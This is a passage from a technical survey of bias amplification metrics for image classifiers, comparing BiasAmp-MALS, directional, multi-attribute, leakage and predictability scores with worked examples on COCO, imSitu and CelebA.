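The 94.1% is the best UrbanCars result in Alavi's comparison, but PEEL only had to choose the right edits from a ready-made set, the benchmark's own operations for swapping backgrounds and objects. A user with a new dataset would have to generate the edits, and only 14–43% of the generated edits that passed the checks changed the type of background. Edits that damage the object are also a risk. In the watermarked version of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when Alavi trained on images with swapped backgrounds and let 5% of the edits replace the bird without changing its label.

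Biases are harder to find when there are many of them. Alavi planted eight shortcuts in pictures of cats and dogs. Changing one shortcut rarely changed the classifier's answer, because the other seven still supported the original answer, and searching for changed answers found nothing in three of five runs. Measuring changes in the scores instead found all eight. An incomplete search can also do harm. When Alavi removed only four of the eight shortcuts, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the remaining four conflicted with the label.

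## How bias amplification is defined and calculated

Another way to judge a classifier is to compare the associations in its predictions with those in its training data. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) did this with imSitu, a set of photographs labelled with an activity and the people and objects involved. The cook was a man in 33% of the training images of cooking and a woman in the rest. After training, the model identified the cook as a man in 16% of the images it labelled as cooking. The gap between women and men had doubled from 34 percentage points to 68.

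"Men Also Like Shopping" (Zhao et al., 2017) tested 212 activities from imSitu and 66 kinds of object from COCO. COCO has no gender labels, so the paper took gender from the image captions and left out images whose captions mentioned both a man and a woman. The gender labels for both datasets record how annotators perceived people, not how those people describe themselves.

### The original score

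The score asks which group appears with an activity or object more often than an even split would give, and how much that group's share grows in the predictions. It is usually called BiasAmp-MALS, after the initials of the paper's title:

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{\text{MALS}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{a,\,t} y_{at}\,\Delta_{at}, \qquad \Delta_{at} = P(\hat A_a = 1 \mid \hat T_t = 1) - P(A_a = 1 \mid T_t = 1)$$

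Here $A_a = 1$ means the image shows group a, $T_t = 1$ means it shows task t (an activity or object), and hats mark predictions. $|\mathcal A|$ and $|\mathcal T|$ are the numbers of groups and tasks. $y_{at}$ is 1 if group a's share of the training images for task t is above $1/|\mathcal A|$, and 0 otherwise. The calculation doesn't require labels for the test images, but it assumes they have the same mix of groups and tasks as the training images.

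In a small example, a training set has 80 images of people who are either painting or not. Two hypothetical models then label 80 new images with the same mix.

| | True labels | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women painting | 30 | 36 | 36 |
| Men painting | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Women not painting | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Men not painting | 30 | 36 | 30 |

Women make up 30 of the 40 painters in the training data and 36 of the 40 people each model labels as painters. Each model's bias amplification is therefore 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15.

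On images held back during development, Zhao and colleagues measured a mean amplification of 0.050 for activities and 0.036 for objects. Activities that already favoured one gender by at least 70% had a higher mean, 0.072. For example, men made up 87.8% of the people "tuning" something in the training data and all of them in the predictions.

### Separating the two directions

Models A and B have the same score but make different mistakes. Model A always gets the gender right, but predicts painting too often for women and too rarely for men. Model B always recognises painting, but labels some of the male painters as women. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, split the score in two to distinguish these cases:

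$$\text{BiasAmp}_{\rightarrow} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A||\mathcal T|}\sum_{a,\,t}\left[\,y_{at}\,\Delta_{at} - (1-y_{at})\,\Delta_{at}\right]$$

$$\Delta_{at} = \begin{cases} P(\hat T_t = 1 \mid A_a = 1) - P(T_t = 1 \mid A_a = 1) & \text{for } A \to T \\ P(\hat A_a = 1 \mid T_t = 1) - P(A_a = 1 \mid T_t = 1) & \text{for } T \to A \end{cases}$$

The switch $y_{at}$ is now 1 if the group and the task occur together more often than they would if they were independent. This accounts for how common each group is. A→T measures how the attribute (here gender) affects the task prediction, and T→A measures how the task affects the attribute prediction. The arrows do not imply causation.

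For Model A, the predicted rate of painting rises from 0.75 to 0.90 among women and falls from 0.25 to 0.10 among men. Men are less likely than women to be painting, so the formula reverses the sign of their change, which makes the A→T score (0.15 + 0.15)/2 = 0.15. Model A's T→A score is zero. Model B scores zero for A→T and 0.15 for T→A.

The new score, A→T, also removes an inconsistency in BiasAmp-MALS. For example, one model might never predict painting for men, while another always predicts it for women. If they make no other errors, each gets ten images wrong. BiasAmp-MALS is 30/30 − 0.75 = 0.25 for the first and 40/50 − 0.75 = 0.05 for the second, but A→T is 0.125 for both.

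Wang and Russakovsky applied this distinction to the published COCO predictions. Men appeared in 70% of the images labelled with a keyboard, but the model predicted a man in 83% of the images where it predicted a keyboard, an increase that Zhao and colleagues had reported as an example of amplification. Yet it predicted keyboards in only 0.20% of images of men, compared with 0.32% in the labels, so it was under-predicting keyboards on men. On images that really contained a keyboard, it predicted a man in 78%, compared with 70% in the labels. The error was therefore mainly in the gender prediction, and retraining the object detector would have been the wrong repair. (About 71% of all the images showed men, so a share of 70% was not really an association with men in the first place.)

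Wang and Russakovsky then trained networks on COCO images in which they masked the people. When the whole person was hidden, amplification in the object predictions (A→T) fell from 0.001 to −0.005, while amplification in the gender predictions (T→A) rose from 0.027 to 0.049, because the network had to guess gender from the objects. Both changes make sense, but the combined score, BiasAmp-MALS, rose from 0.010 to 0.019 and doesn't show the first. They also point out that a system that doesn't predict gender has no T→A amplification, and that few applications need to predict it.

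### What gaps in accuracy miss

A difference in accuracy between groups does not reveal whether a model has strengthened an association or weakened it. In the painting example, suppose a model is right about every man but wrong about six women:

| Women predicted to be painting | Accuracy on women | Painters found | False alarms among non-painters | A→T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 of 40 (30 is correct) | 85% | 100% | 60% | +0.075 |
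| 24 of 40 | 85% | 80% | 0% | −0.075 |

Accuracy differs by 15 points between men and women in both rows. In the first row, only the rate of false alarms differs between them, and in the second, only the share of painters the classifier finds. The A→T score includes both kinds of difference and has opposite signs in the two rows.

It does so by counting predictions without checking whether each one is right. Within a group, when the labels come from the same images, the change in rate is simply

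$$\Delta = \frac{\text{false positives} - \text{false negatives}}{\text{images in the group}}$$

*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) uses a similar breakdown for automated scoring of students' work, in which amplification means too many undeserved high scores for native speakers and too many undeserved low scores for students still learning English. A model scores zero if it is perfect or if its two kinds of error cancel. For example, if the model in the first row also missed six of the women who were painting, its A→T score would fall to zero and its accuracy on women would fall to 70%.

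A negative bias amplification score is not better than zero. Minimising the signed score produces classifiers with a strong bias in the opposite direction, so *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit for measuring and enforcing fairness, minimises its absolute value.

Neither score works well when the labels are balanced. Suppose half of the women and half of the men are painting, and a model predicts painting for 60% of the women and 40% of the men. No pair is positively associated in the training data, so the directional formula gives both changes a minus sign and they cancel to zero. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, argue that such a gap can come from something nobody annotated, for example if women wear hairnets in the cooking pictures and men don't. Their alternative trains a small extra model to predict the task from the attribute, once for the true labels and once for the classifier's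 predictions. With Ψ for how well it does each time, the A→T version is

$$\text{DPA} = \frac{\Psi_{\text{predictions}} - \Psi_{\text{labels}}}{\Psi_{\text{predictions}} + \Psi_{\text{labels}}}$$

In the balanced example, gender predicts the true labels with 50% accuracy and the model's predictions with 60%, so the score is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. This measure cannot detect a classifier that exactly reverses an association, because gender would predict its answers as accurately as it predicts the labels, and the score would be zero.

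### Training labels as the standard

All of these scores use the training labels as the baseline. A model that exactly reproduced the 33% share of male cooks would score zero for cooking, whether or not that share is acceptable. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, point out that if an advantaged group gets the preferred outcome more often in the training data, a model without amplification must also favor that group.

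Wang and Russakovsky give the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its bias amplification by race was close to zero at almost every threshold for calling someone high-risk. Yet at every realistic threshold, the share of people wrongly classed as high-risk differed greatly between the two racial groups they compared. Training labels in criminal justice usually come from arrest records, which have their own biases.

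The choice of baseline can change the sign of the score. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in pronouns in sentences about occupations. For the same outputs, the T→A score was 0.137 against an even split between "he" and "she", 0.037 against the frequencies in Wikipedia, and −0.125 against American labour statistics. The score suits object recognition better than sentence completion or predictions about a person's future, because a prediction that a photograph shows a keyboard can be compared with a fact.

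### Thresholds and random seeds

Much of the amplification first reported for COCO came from the threshold for predicting "man". The model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the test images, although men appeared in 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the threshold so that the model predicted men as often as they appeared in the validation images, BiasAmp-MALS on the test set fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' correction, which adjusts all the predictions together to keep each object's gender ratio near its training value, had reduced the score only to 0.021.

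One threshold could have such a large effect because men were the majority for 86.6% of the objects. Predicting men slightly too often raised men's share for nearly all the objects. The original 0.040 therefore came mostly from predicting "man" too often in general, and is weak evidence that the model had exaggerated particular stereotypes.

Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, found a similar effect on CelebA with a variant of the score that uses the test labels as its baseline. For most attributes, their networks did not predict the rarer value often enough. Setting a single threshold for each attribute, without using the identity categories, almost eliminated amplification in ordinary networks and in pruned ones with up to 90% of their weights removed. For the attribute "oval face", amplification by gender also varied with training, from about 0.15 in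 a network trained on that attribute alone to 0.04 in one trained on all 40 attributes together.

Random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and the order of its training images, also affect measured bias amplification. Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of network five times each to recognise big noses and youth in CelebA. The networks ranked consistently on average precision, a measure of accuracy, but their ranges of amplification overlapped too much to rank them. Changing the ratio of majority to minority images had an effect well beyond this noise. They also surveyed 48 recent fairness papers, of which 25 had no error bars for a fairness measure.

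### A controlled study

Photographs of people contain too many associations to isolate what causes amplification, so Hall and colleagues created artificial groups. They used small images from standard datasets of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and objects (CIFAR-100). They randomly assigned half of the original classes to a positive class and half to a negative one. They inverted some of the images, like photographic negatives, so that inverted images formed one group and the rest formed the other. A network could tell the groups apart with 100% accuracy on the clothing and 96% on the objects. They inverted a share ½ − ε of the positive images and ½ + ε of the negative ones, so the bias ratio q is ½ + ε. They repeated most experiments with 20 random class assignments and measured A→T on test images with the same bias.

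When the data had no bias, there was no amplification. At intermediate levels of bias, the networks consistently amplified it, and amplification increased with the bias until the bias was nearly complete. At ε = 0.5, where inversion determines the class, amplification was zero on the clothing images and negative on the object images, probably because the network sometimes failed to recognise that an image was inverted.

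The return to zero follows from the formula. At ε = 0.3, 80% of the non-inverted images are positive, so a network that used only inversion would label them all positive and score 0.2. When classes are equally common, a model that relies only on the bias attribute scores 1 − q, the highest possible score. In UrbanCars, where q is 0.95, a classifier that used only the background would score 0.05 but misclassify every car with an uncommon background. Scores from datasets with different bias ratios are therefore not directly comparable, and a model with a low score can still have very low worst-group accuracy.

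The other experiments varied the network and its training on the CIFAR images:

- **Capacity.** Networks had between 8 and 110 layers and between 4 and 64 channels in the first layer, with weight decay from 0.00001 to 0.01. Amplification was lowest at intermediate capacity and rose in both directions. Accuracy kept rising with depth and width. The best weight decay was 0.00019 for accuracy and 0.00052 for low amplification, so tuning for one slightly worsens the other.
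- **Amount of data.** Networks trained on between 10% and 100% of the images, with the same number of updates. Amplification first rose as the data shrank, then fell when very little was left.
- **Training time.** At ε = 0.3, amplification was strongest early in training and declined as accuracy improved. It crept up again at the end, after the last reduction in the step size.

Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks rely on inversion because it is easy to detect, while large ones learn both cues and use inversion to become more confident. Networks trained on very little data may overfit so badly that they never learn the association. Hall and colleagues did not test these explanations separately, and they found only a weak link between overconfidence and amplification.

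They tested their explanation for the early peak by swapping the roles, so that the network had to recognise inversion and the object was the bias attribute. The network then weakened the association early in training instead of amplifying it. In another test, they blended a picture that determined the class with one that determined the group. Amplification was negative when the class picture dominated and became positive as the group picture grew more visible. This matches Nam and colleagues' finding that a skewed cue does harm only when it is easier to learn than the intended one.

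The study covers two classes and two artificial groups. Tuning a network for low amplification, as the study advises, also requires group labels.

### Why models amplify

Some amplification occurs because a classifier must choose a single label. Suppose 100 images of cooks are too blurred to reveal the cook's gender, and 70 of the cooks are women. A well-calibrated model gives "woman" a probability of 0.7 for every image, which matches the data exactly, but choosing the most likely label gives "woman" all 100 times. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) observes that drawing each label at random according to the model's probabilities would preserve the 70%. However, this would mislabel more images.

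Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, found that mean amplification on imSitu was 0.097 in the model's top predictions and 0.032 in its probabilities. After they corrected the probabilities, reducing that amplification to −0.005, the top predictions still had an amplification of 0.067. So about two thirds of the original effect came from taking only the most probable prediction. The remaining third is harder to explain, though they suspect overfitting, which makes the probabilities more extreme.

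Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, proved that choosing the most likely label can over-represent the most common class even when the probabilities are calibrated, and that the size of this effect depends on how uncertain the predictions are. In a commercial file of American voters, the labels undercounted African-American voters in North Carolina by 28.2%. Choosing the most likely label accounted for 11.9 percentage points of this, and miscalibrated probabilities accounted for the rest.

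Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, derived the size of the effect for the most accurate classifier possible. They define amplification as over-predicting a class, without reference to groups. Their data have bell-shaped features, a share p of positive images, and a distance D between the two class averages, measured in standard deviations. The excess of positive predictions is

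$$B = 1 - p - (1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\beta + \tfrac{D}{2}\right) - p\,\Phi\!\left(\beta - \tfrac{D}{2}\right), \qquad \beta = -\frac{1}{D}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula extends to groups if the classifier can recognise them, because it then applies within each one. With the painting rates of 75% for women and 25% for men, it gives:

| Distance D | Women predicted to be painting | Men predicted to be painting | A→T | Accuracy |
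|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.238 | 75.1% |
| 2 | 78.6% | 21.4% | 0.036 | 87.3% |
| 4 | 75.2% | 24.8% | 0.002 | 98.1% |

When the evidence for painting is weak, the best guess depends mostly on the person's gender. The resulting amplification doesn't mean that training went wrong, and only better evidence can remove it without lowering accuracy. Weak evidence may also partly explain the strong amplification on imSitu, where the model of Zhao and colleagues scored only about 24% on the standard measure of accuracy.

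Other amplification is avoidable. Leino and colleagues also showed that gradient descent gives too much weight to weakly predictive features when training data are scarce. If most of those features point towards one class, their errors add up and the classifier over-predicts that class, even when both classes are equally common. Removing such features from a network that labelled CelebA faces as "attractive" or not eliminated 95% of the over-prediction.

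Later theory adds competition between cues as a third cause. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small nonlinear network whose intended rule combines two inputs, neither of which is informative alone, while a spurious feature predicts the label directly. The spurious feature competes with the intended rule and eventually suppresses it. The proof that this always happens applies to the case where the spurious correlation is as strong as possible, and in that case the amplification score cannot rise any further.

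Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) define bias amplification differently in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*. Following Bell and Sagun, they divide the gap in error between two groups under one model trained on both by the gap when a separate model is trained on each group. A ratio above 1 counts as amplification. They derived formulas for both gaps for a linear model that stands in for a simple network, and found that the ratio can exceed 1 even when the groups are equally large and there is no spurious correlation. The ratio was generally above 1 when the model had more parameters than training examples, and below 1 when it had fewer.

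Training one model on both groups can also narrow the gap in error between them. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then mislabelled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. Networks trained separately on each colour differed widely in error, but a shared network did about equally well on both because it could learn the shapes from the more accurately labelled red digits.

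The two definitions can give different results for the same stage of training. In the linear theory, a briefly trained model has a ratio close to 1, meaning no amplification, whereas Hall and colleagues measured the most amplification early in training. Their networks had an easy cue correlated with the label, which the linear model lacked. Whether early stopping reduces bias amplification therefore depends on the definition used and on whether the data contain a shortcut.

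## How unequal group sizes distort amplification scores

BiasAmp-MALS, the original amplification score, links a task to whichever group supplies most of its training images. This works when the groups are about the same size. When one group is much larger, it can supply most of the images for a task even though its members are less likely than members of other groups to be doing that task.

### When the larger group looks associated

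Wang and Russakovsky illustrate the error with 120 images:

| | Negative | Positive | Rate of positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60 | 30 | 33% |
| Group 2 | 10 | 20 | 67% |

An image from group 2 is twice as likely to be positive as one from group 1. A model that always identifies the group correctly, but labels all of group 1 negative and all of group 2 positive, exaggerates this real association as far as possible. However, group 1 supplies 30 of the 50 positive training images, so BiasAmp-MALS treats group 1 as the group associated with the positive label. The model labels 30 images positive, all from group 2, so the score is 0/30 − 30/50 = −0.6, which would normally mean that the model had weakened the association.

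The directional score instead asks whether group and task occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Group 1 makes up 75% of the images, and 41.7% of all images are positive, so independence would put 31.3% of the images in the "group 1, positive" cell. The actual figure is 25%, so the association is negative and the formula reverses the sign of group 1's change. For group 2 the figures are 10.4% and 16.7%, so the association is positive. The result is

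$$A \to T = \tfrac12\left[-\left(0 - \tfrac13\right) + \left(1 - \tfrac23\right)\right] = +0.33$$

With two groups, this error occurs in BiasAmp-MALS whenever the larger group's share of the task lies between one half and its share of the whole dataset. Here its share of the task is 0.6, which lies between 0.5 and its dataset share of 0.75. The error can't occur when the groups are equally large, because both limits are then one half.

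COCO has about 2.5 times as many images of men as of women, so men appear in about 71% of the images. BiasAmp-MALS therefore gets the direction of the association wrong for any object whose images show men between 50% and 71% of the time. Men appear in 56% of the images with an oven, so the metric associates ovens with men, although ovens are actually associated with women. In the published predictions, men's share of the oven images fell by ten percentage points. BiasAmp-MALS scores this as −0.10, a reduction in bias, when the model had in fact strengthened the link between women and ovens. The model predicted "man" too often overall, so its overall error cannot explain the fall.

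Adding a third group creates a different problem. Suppose the groups have 40 positives out of 50, 10 out of 50 and 20 out of 30. Only the first has more than a third of all positives, so BiasAmp-MALS excludes the other two. A model that is always right about the first group, never predicts a positive for the second and always predicts a positive for the third would score zero on BiasAmp-MALS but 0.18 on the directional metric.

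The directional score is also sensitive to group size, because it gives every group the same weight. In the example with 120 images, changing one prediction in group 2 moves the score three times as far as changing one in group 1.

### Skews that appear only in combinations

Balancing a dataset one attribute at a time can leave a skew in how the attributes combine. Take an invented dataset with 100 images of women and 100 of men:

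| | Laptop and book | Laptop only | Book only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Men | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

Half of the women and half of the men have a laptop, and half of each group have a book, but women make up 80% of the images with both objects. In imSitu, men outnumber women both in images of unloading and in images taken indoors, but images of unloading indoors show more women, often with laundry or dishes.

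*Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2022) tested whether a network can amplify such a skew. The researchers split the ten handwritten digits into two arbitrary groups and made three corner pixels of each image white or black. Each pixel was white equally often in both groups, but the combinations were skewed. They then trained a small network to predict the group and the colors of the three pixels.

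| White pixels | One group's share in training | Its share in the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| All three | 0.94 | 1.00 |

All the single-attribute scores were 0.0. BiasAmp-MALS had to be 0.0 because it counts a group only if that group has more than half of an attribute's images, and neither group did. The changes in the table are better evidence that the network exaggerated the skew.

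To include such changes, Zhao and colleagues extended the score to combinations of attributes:

$$\text{Multi}_{\text{MALS}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{g,\,m}|\Delta_{gm}|, \qquad \Delta_{gm} = \mathbb 1\!\left[b_{\text{train}}(m,g) > \tfrac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\right]\left(b_{\text{pred}}(m,g) - b_{\text{train}}(m,g)\right)$$

Here b(m, g) is group g's share of the images with combination m, and the bracketed condition equals 1 if true and 0 if not. $|\mathcal G|$ is the number of groups and $|\mathcal M|$ is the number of combinations, including single attributes. The paper multiplies its scores by 100 and reports the variance of the changes. The digit test scored 9.2 on this scale, but an appendix gives 5.0 ± 4.5 for what seems to be the same set-up, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

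### Changes that cancel

The formula uses an absolute value because changes in opposite directions can cancel. In another digit experiment, one network changed the group shares of two pixels by +0.61 and −0.60, but its BiasAmp-MALS score was about zero. Changes also canceled in an experiment on photographs, where Zhao and colleagues duplicated imSitu images until each activity and location was about equally common for men and women. The T→A score for single attributes, on the paper's scale, was 0.7 with signed changes and 11.9 with absolute ones.

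With two groups, taking absolute values also gives the same score whichever group the formula selects, because any gain for one group is an equal loss for the other. The example with 120 images would score 0.6 either way.

However, the absolute score does not distinguish between strengthening an association and weakening it. In that example, a model that labelled half of each group positive would remove the association completely. Its directional score would be −0.17, but its absolute score would be +0.17. Tokas and colleagues show that the directional form of the multi-attribute score reduces to a plain average of absolute changes, so the step that decides whether an association is positive or negative has no effect.

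Zhao and colleagues accept this, because a weaker association can be harmful too. Women appear in 52% of the imSitu training images of typing, and a model that under-predicts women typing could reinforce a stereotype. They suggest reporting both signed and absolute scores.

### Remedies that lower one score and raise the other

Zhao and colleagues also tested methods for reducing single-attribute bias. Data repair discards images until attributes that occur together are better represented in each group. Adversarial training penalises a network if a second network can predict the group from the first network's features. The groups are men and women in COCO and imSitu, and three hair colours in CelebA.

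| Dataset | Method | BiasAmp-MALS | Multi-MALS |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | None | −0.6 | 14.5 |
| | Data repair | 0.3 | 17.2 |
| CelebA | None | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| | Adversarial training | 1.0 | 27.4 |
| imSitu | None | 2.5 | 37.5 |
| | Data repair | −1.8 | 16.2 |

On COCO and CelebA, these methods brought the single-attribute score closer to zero but raised the multi-attribute score. On imSitu, however, data repair improved both scores.

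Domain-independent training lowered the COCO score to 12.6, but this version used each test image's true gender label to choose which of the model's outputs to read. Three other versions that did not use the label each scored at least 31.3.

### Noise that looks like amplification

A set of n attributes has 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, so three pixels give seven and the 23 CelebA attributes give about 8.4 million. The test set used to compare the remedies had 11,351 images. The score counts equally every combination that occurs at least once in both the training and test data, so many of the combinations it includes must appear in very few images.

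Suppose that women make up exactly 80% of the training images with some combination, that the same is true of the population, and that the test set contains 25 such images. Even a perfect model will rarely give a share of exactly 0.8, because the 25 images are a random sample. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{25}} = 0.08$$

For a bell-shaped distribution, the average absolute error is about 0.8 standard errors, which is 0.064 here, or 6.4 on the paper's scale (the exact binomial figure is 6.3). Averaging over many combinations doesn't remove this error, because absolute errors can't cancel each other as signed errors would.

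| Test images with the combination | Expected score of a perfect model |
|---|---|
| 400 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 3.2 |
| 25 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 32 |

A perfect model could therefore get the 14.5 measured on COCO without any remedy if each combination had about five test images and a true share of 0.8. Interpreting the score requires knowing how many test images each combination has, because noise could account for some or all of it.

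Noise in the training data also distorts the scores. Take a combination that is equally common among men and women, and occurs once in training and once in the test set. If the training image shows a woman, women's share in training is 100%. Half the time the test image also shows a woman and the change is zero, and otherwise it shows a man and the change is −100 points. A perfect model would average −50 points with signed changes and +50 with absolute ones. The formula always selects a group with an above-average share in training, and in a small sample a high share is partly luck, which does not carry over to new images.

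The scores on the balanced datasets fit this pattern. On COCO, Multi-MALS was −16.3 with signed changes and 21.9 with absolute ones, so increases contributed 2.8 and decreases 19.1. Decreases also outweighed increases on imSitu and CelebA. Most of what the absolute score counted as amplification was therefore movement away from the training association. Model errors may have caused some of it, but sampling noise would produce the same result. Duplicating images to balance the data makes the problem harder to spot, because a combination found in only one photograph can appear to occur in several.

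The gender share for images with both a bus and a banana had one of the largest changes, 100 points in all five training runs. With two groups, the formula counts only a group that has more than half of the training images, so its share cannot rise by more than 50 points. The share must therefore have fallen from 100% to zero, most likely in a handful of images. Another of the largest changes was for a combination of six objects, including a cake and a microwave. A model may never predict all six together, and the formula does not define a share in that case.

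These problems hardly affect the digit test, which divides a large dataset among only seven combinations, but they make the results for remedies less certain. Data repair, for example, cut the COCO training set from 18,177 images to 6,000, which may explain part of the increase in its score. Scoring the true test labels as if they were predictions would show how much of each score a perfect model would get.

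### Leaving out rare combinations or giving them less weight

Dwivedi and colleagues argue that rare combinations influence the score, which they call multi-attribute bias amplification (MABA), too much, and they propose two variants. Minimum-support MABA ignores any pairing of a group and a combination with τ or fewer training images. Weighted MABA multiplies each change by that pairing's share of the training data.

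An invented case with three combinations illustrates the difference:

| Combination | Training images | Change in group share |
|---|---|---|
| Chair and book | 2,000 | 1 point |
| Cup and sink | 100 | 20 points |
| Bus and banana | 4 | 50 points |

- Equal weights: (1 + 20 + 50) / 3 = 23.7
- Minimum support of 20 images: (1 + 20) / 2 = 10.5
- Weighted by frequency: (2,000 × 1 + 100 × 20 + 4 × 50) / 2,104 = 2.0

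The minimum-support variant removes the unreliable 50-point change, but it would do so even if the model really treated people with bananas on buses differently. Someone also has to choose the threshold. Weighting keeps every combination but nearly eliminates the 20-point change for cups and sinks, even though 100 images are enough to take that change seriously.

On COCO, the choice of variant affected how the training methods ranked:

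| | ERM | BAdd | GMBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 8.55 | 9.46 | 7.88 |
| Minimum support | 8.53 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Weighted | 8.84 | 2.60 | 0.35 |

With equal weights, BAdd looks worse than ERM and GMBM looks only slightly better, but both are clearly better than ERM with either variant. Rare combinations must therefore have produced most of their original scores. The threshold made no difference on CelebA, where the only bias attributes were lipstick and heavy makeup.

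The paper's minimum-support formula still divides by the number of all combinations, so each combination it leaves out counts as a change of zero. In the invented case, this would give 7.0 instead of 10.5. The weighted formula also divides by the number of combinations, although its weights already add up to 1. The published scores cannot have come from that version, because with two groups its result can never exceed the equal-weight score, and the published weighted score on COCO does (8.84 against 8.55). Without the extra division, the formula is an ordinary weighted average, as in the calculation above.

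None of these versions can replace worst-group accuracy. In the UrbanCars training set, 3,610 urban cars and 10 country cars have both an urban background and an urban object. ERM correctly classifies roughly 99.2% of such urban cars and 28.4% of such country cars. In test data with the same mix, urban cars would make up 99.7% of the images with this combination, and ERM would label 99.1% of all these images "urban". Every version would give a difference of 0.6 points for this combination, even though ERM misclassifies most of the country cars.

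Both variants still compare predictions with the training data, so Dwivedi and colleagues propose another score, Scaled Bias Amplification, which uses test labels instead.

### Measuring leakage

Another family of scores uses prediction instead of counting combinations. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained an auxiliary network to predict a person's gender from only the list of objects or activities in an image. They called the network's accuracy leakage, measured it for the true labels and for a classifier's outputs, and defined amplification as the difference. They trained and tested the network on equal numbers of men and women so that it could not score well just by guessing the larger group.

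A classifier makes mistakes, and mistakes usually make gender harder to guess. For a fair comparison, Wang and colleagues randomly changed some of the true labels until they were only as accurate as the classifier's predictions. The results, for classifiers that did not have to predict gender, were:

| Dataset | Leakage from true labels with random errors | Leakage from the classifier | Amplification |
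|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| imSitu | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

In the balanced versions, each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and women, so the true labels revealed almost nothing about gender. The classifiers' outputs still contained information about gender. Wang and colleagues suggest that the classifiers were using unlabelled features of the images, such as children in pictures of cooking.

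One weakness of this comparison is that the auxiliary network received the true labels as yes or no, but received the classifier's outputs as continuous scores, which contain more information. Suppose a classifier correctly finds a cup in every image, with a score of 3 for images of women and 2 for images of men. Its answers are identical for both groups, but its scores reveal gender perfectly. Some of the measured amplification may therefore be in the classifier's confidence and not in its answers.

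Leakage also depends on how good the auxiliary network is, so the measured value is a lower bound. On COCO, varying the network's design and the amount of training data gave leakage values between 68.5% and 71.0%. That 2.5-point range is small compared with an amplification of 9.9 points, but large enough to hide a difference between two similar classifiers.

### Predictability in each direction

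Unlike leakage, the predictability score of Tokas and colleagues (DPA) separates the two directions of amplification, because it also has a T→A version that predicts the attribute from the task.

In one test, researchers masked the person in a balanced set of 6,156 COCO images, which forced a network to guess gender from the surroundings. As they masked more of the person, the T→A version of DPA rose from 0.02 to 0.10, while the directional score stayed at zero. A separate estimate of how much the network relied on pixels outside the person also rose. On an unbalanced set, both DPA and the directional score increased.

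In another test, they trained nine networks on imSitu and ranked them by how sensitive their activity predictions were to the concept of gender. DPA gave the same ranking on balanced data and swapped two adjacent networks on unbalanced data. However, the scores were tiny, ranging from 0.00003 to 0.0034 on balanced data, so the ranking depends on very small differences.

In the third test, the task was to recognise images with a sink, and the researchers planted a hidden cue, a single pixel, more often in sink images with men and in other images with women. Gender and sinks remained balanced. As the planted skew increased from 5 to 20 percentage points, DPA rose from 0.08 to 0.14, and the directional score stayed at zero. The multi-attribute score also rose steadily, from 0.26 to 0.30, which contradicts Tokas and colleagues' conclusion that only DPA detected the growing bias. DPA's advantage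 over the multi-attribute score is that DPA can also be negative.

Unequal numbers can produce a nonzero DPA score even when there is no bias. Tokas and colleagues give the example of a company that hires 50 of 200 male applicants and 25 of 100 female ones. The rate is 25% for both, so sex and hiring are unrelated. But always guessing "rejected" is right 75% of the time, and DPA counts this predictability as bias. A model that rejected everyone would treat men and women alike, yet before any adjustment for accuracy its DPA would be (1 − 0.75) / (1 + 0.75) = 0.14. Tokas and colleagues recommend the directional score for such data.

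In tests with networks of different sizes, the choice of auxiliary predictor affected DPA less than it affected leakage. Dividing by the sum of the two predictabilities probably reduces this effect, though a score limited to the range −1 to 1 also has less room to vary. If the predictor's success is measured by accuracy and the two classes are equally common, a competent predictor is right at least half the time, so DPA cannot go much beyond ±0.33. It can come close to 1 when success is measured by the inverse of the predictor's loss, as Tokas and colleagues did in some tests. Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same measure.

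An auxiliary predictor also can't detect bias that is missing from its input. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, selected image captions in which men and women appeared equally often with each object but with different verbs, such as "lay" or "sit" for a bed. DPA's predictor received only the gender and object labels, and its accuracy stayed at 50% however skewed the verbs were. A predictor given the captions, with the gender words removed, reached 64% at the weakest skew and 89% at the strongest.

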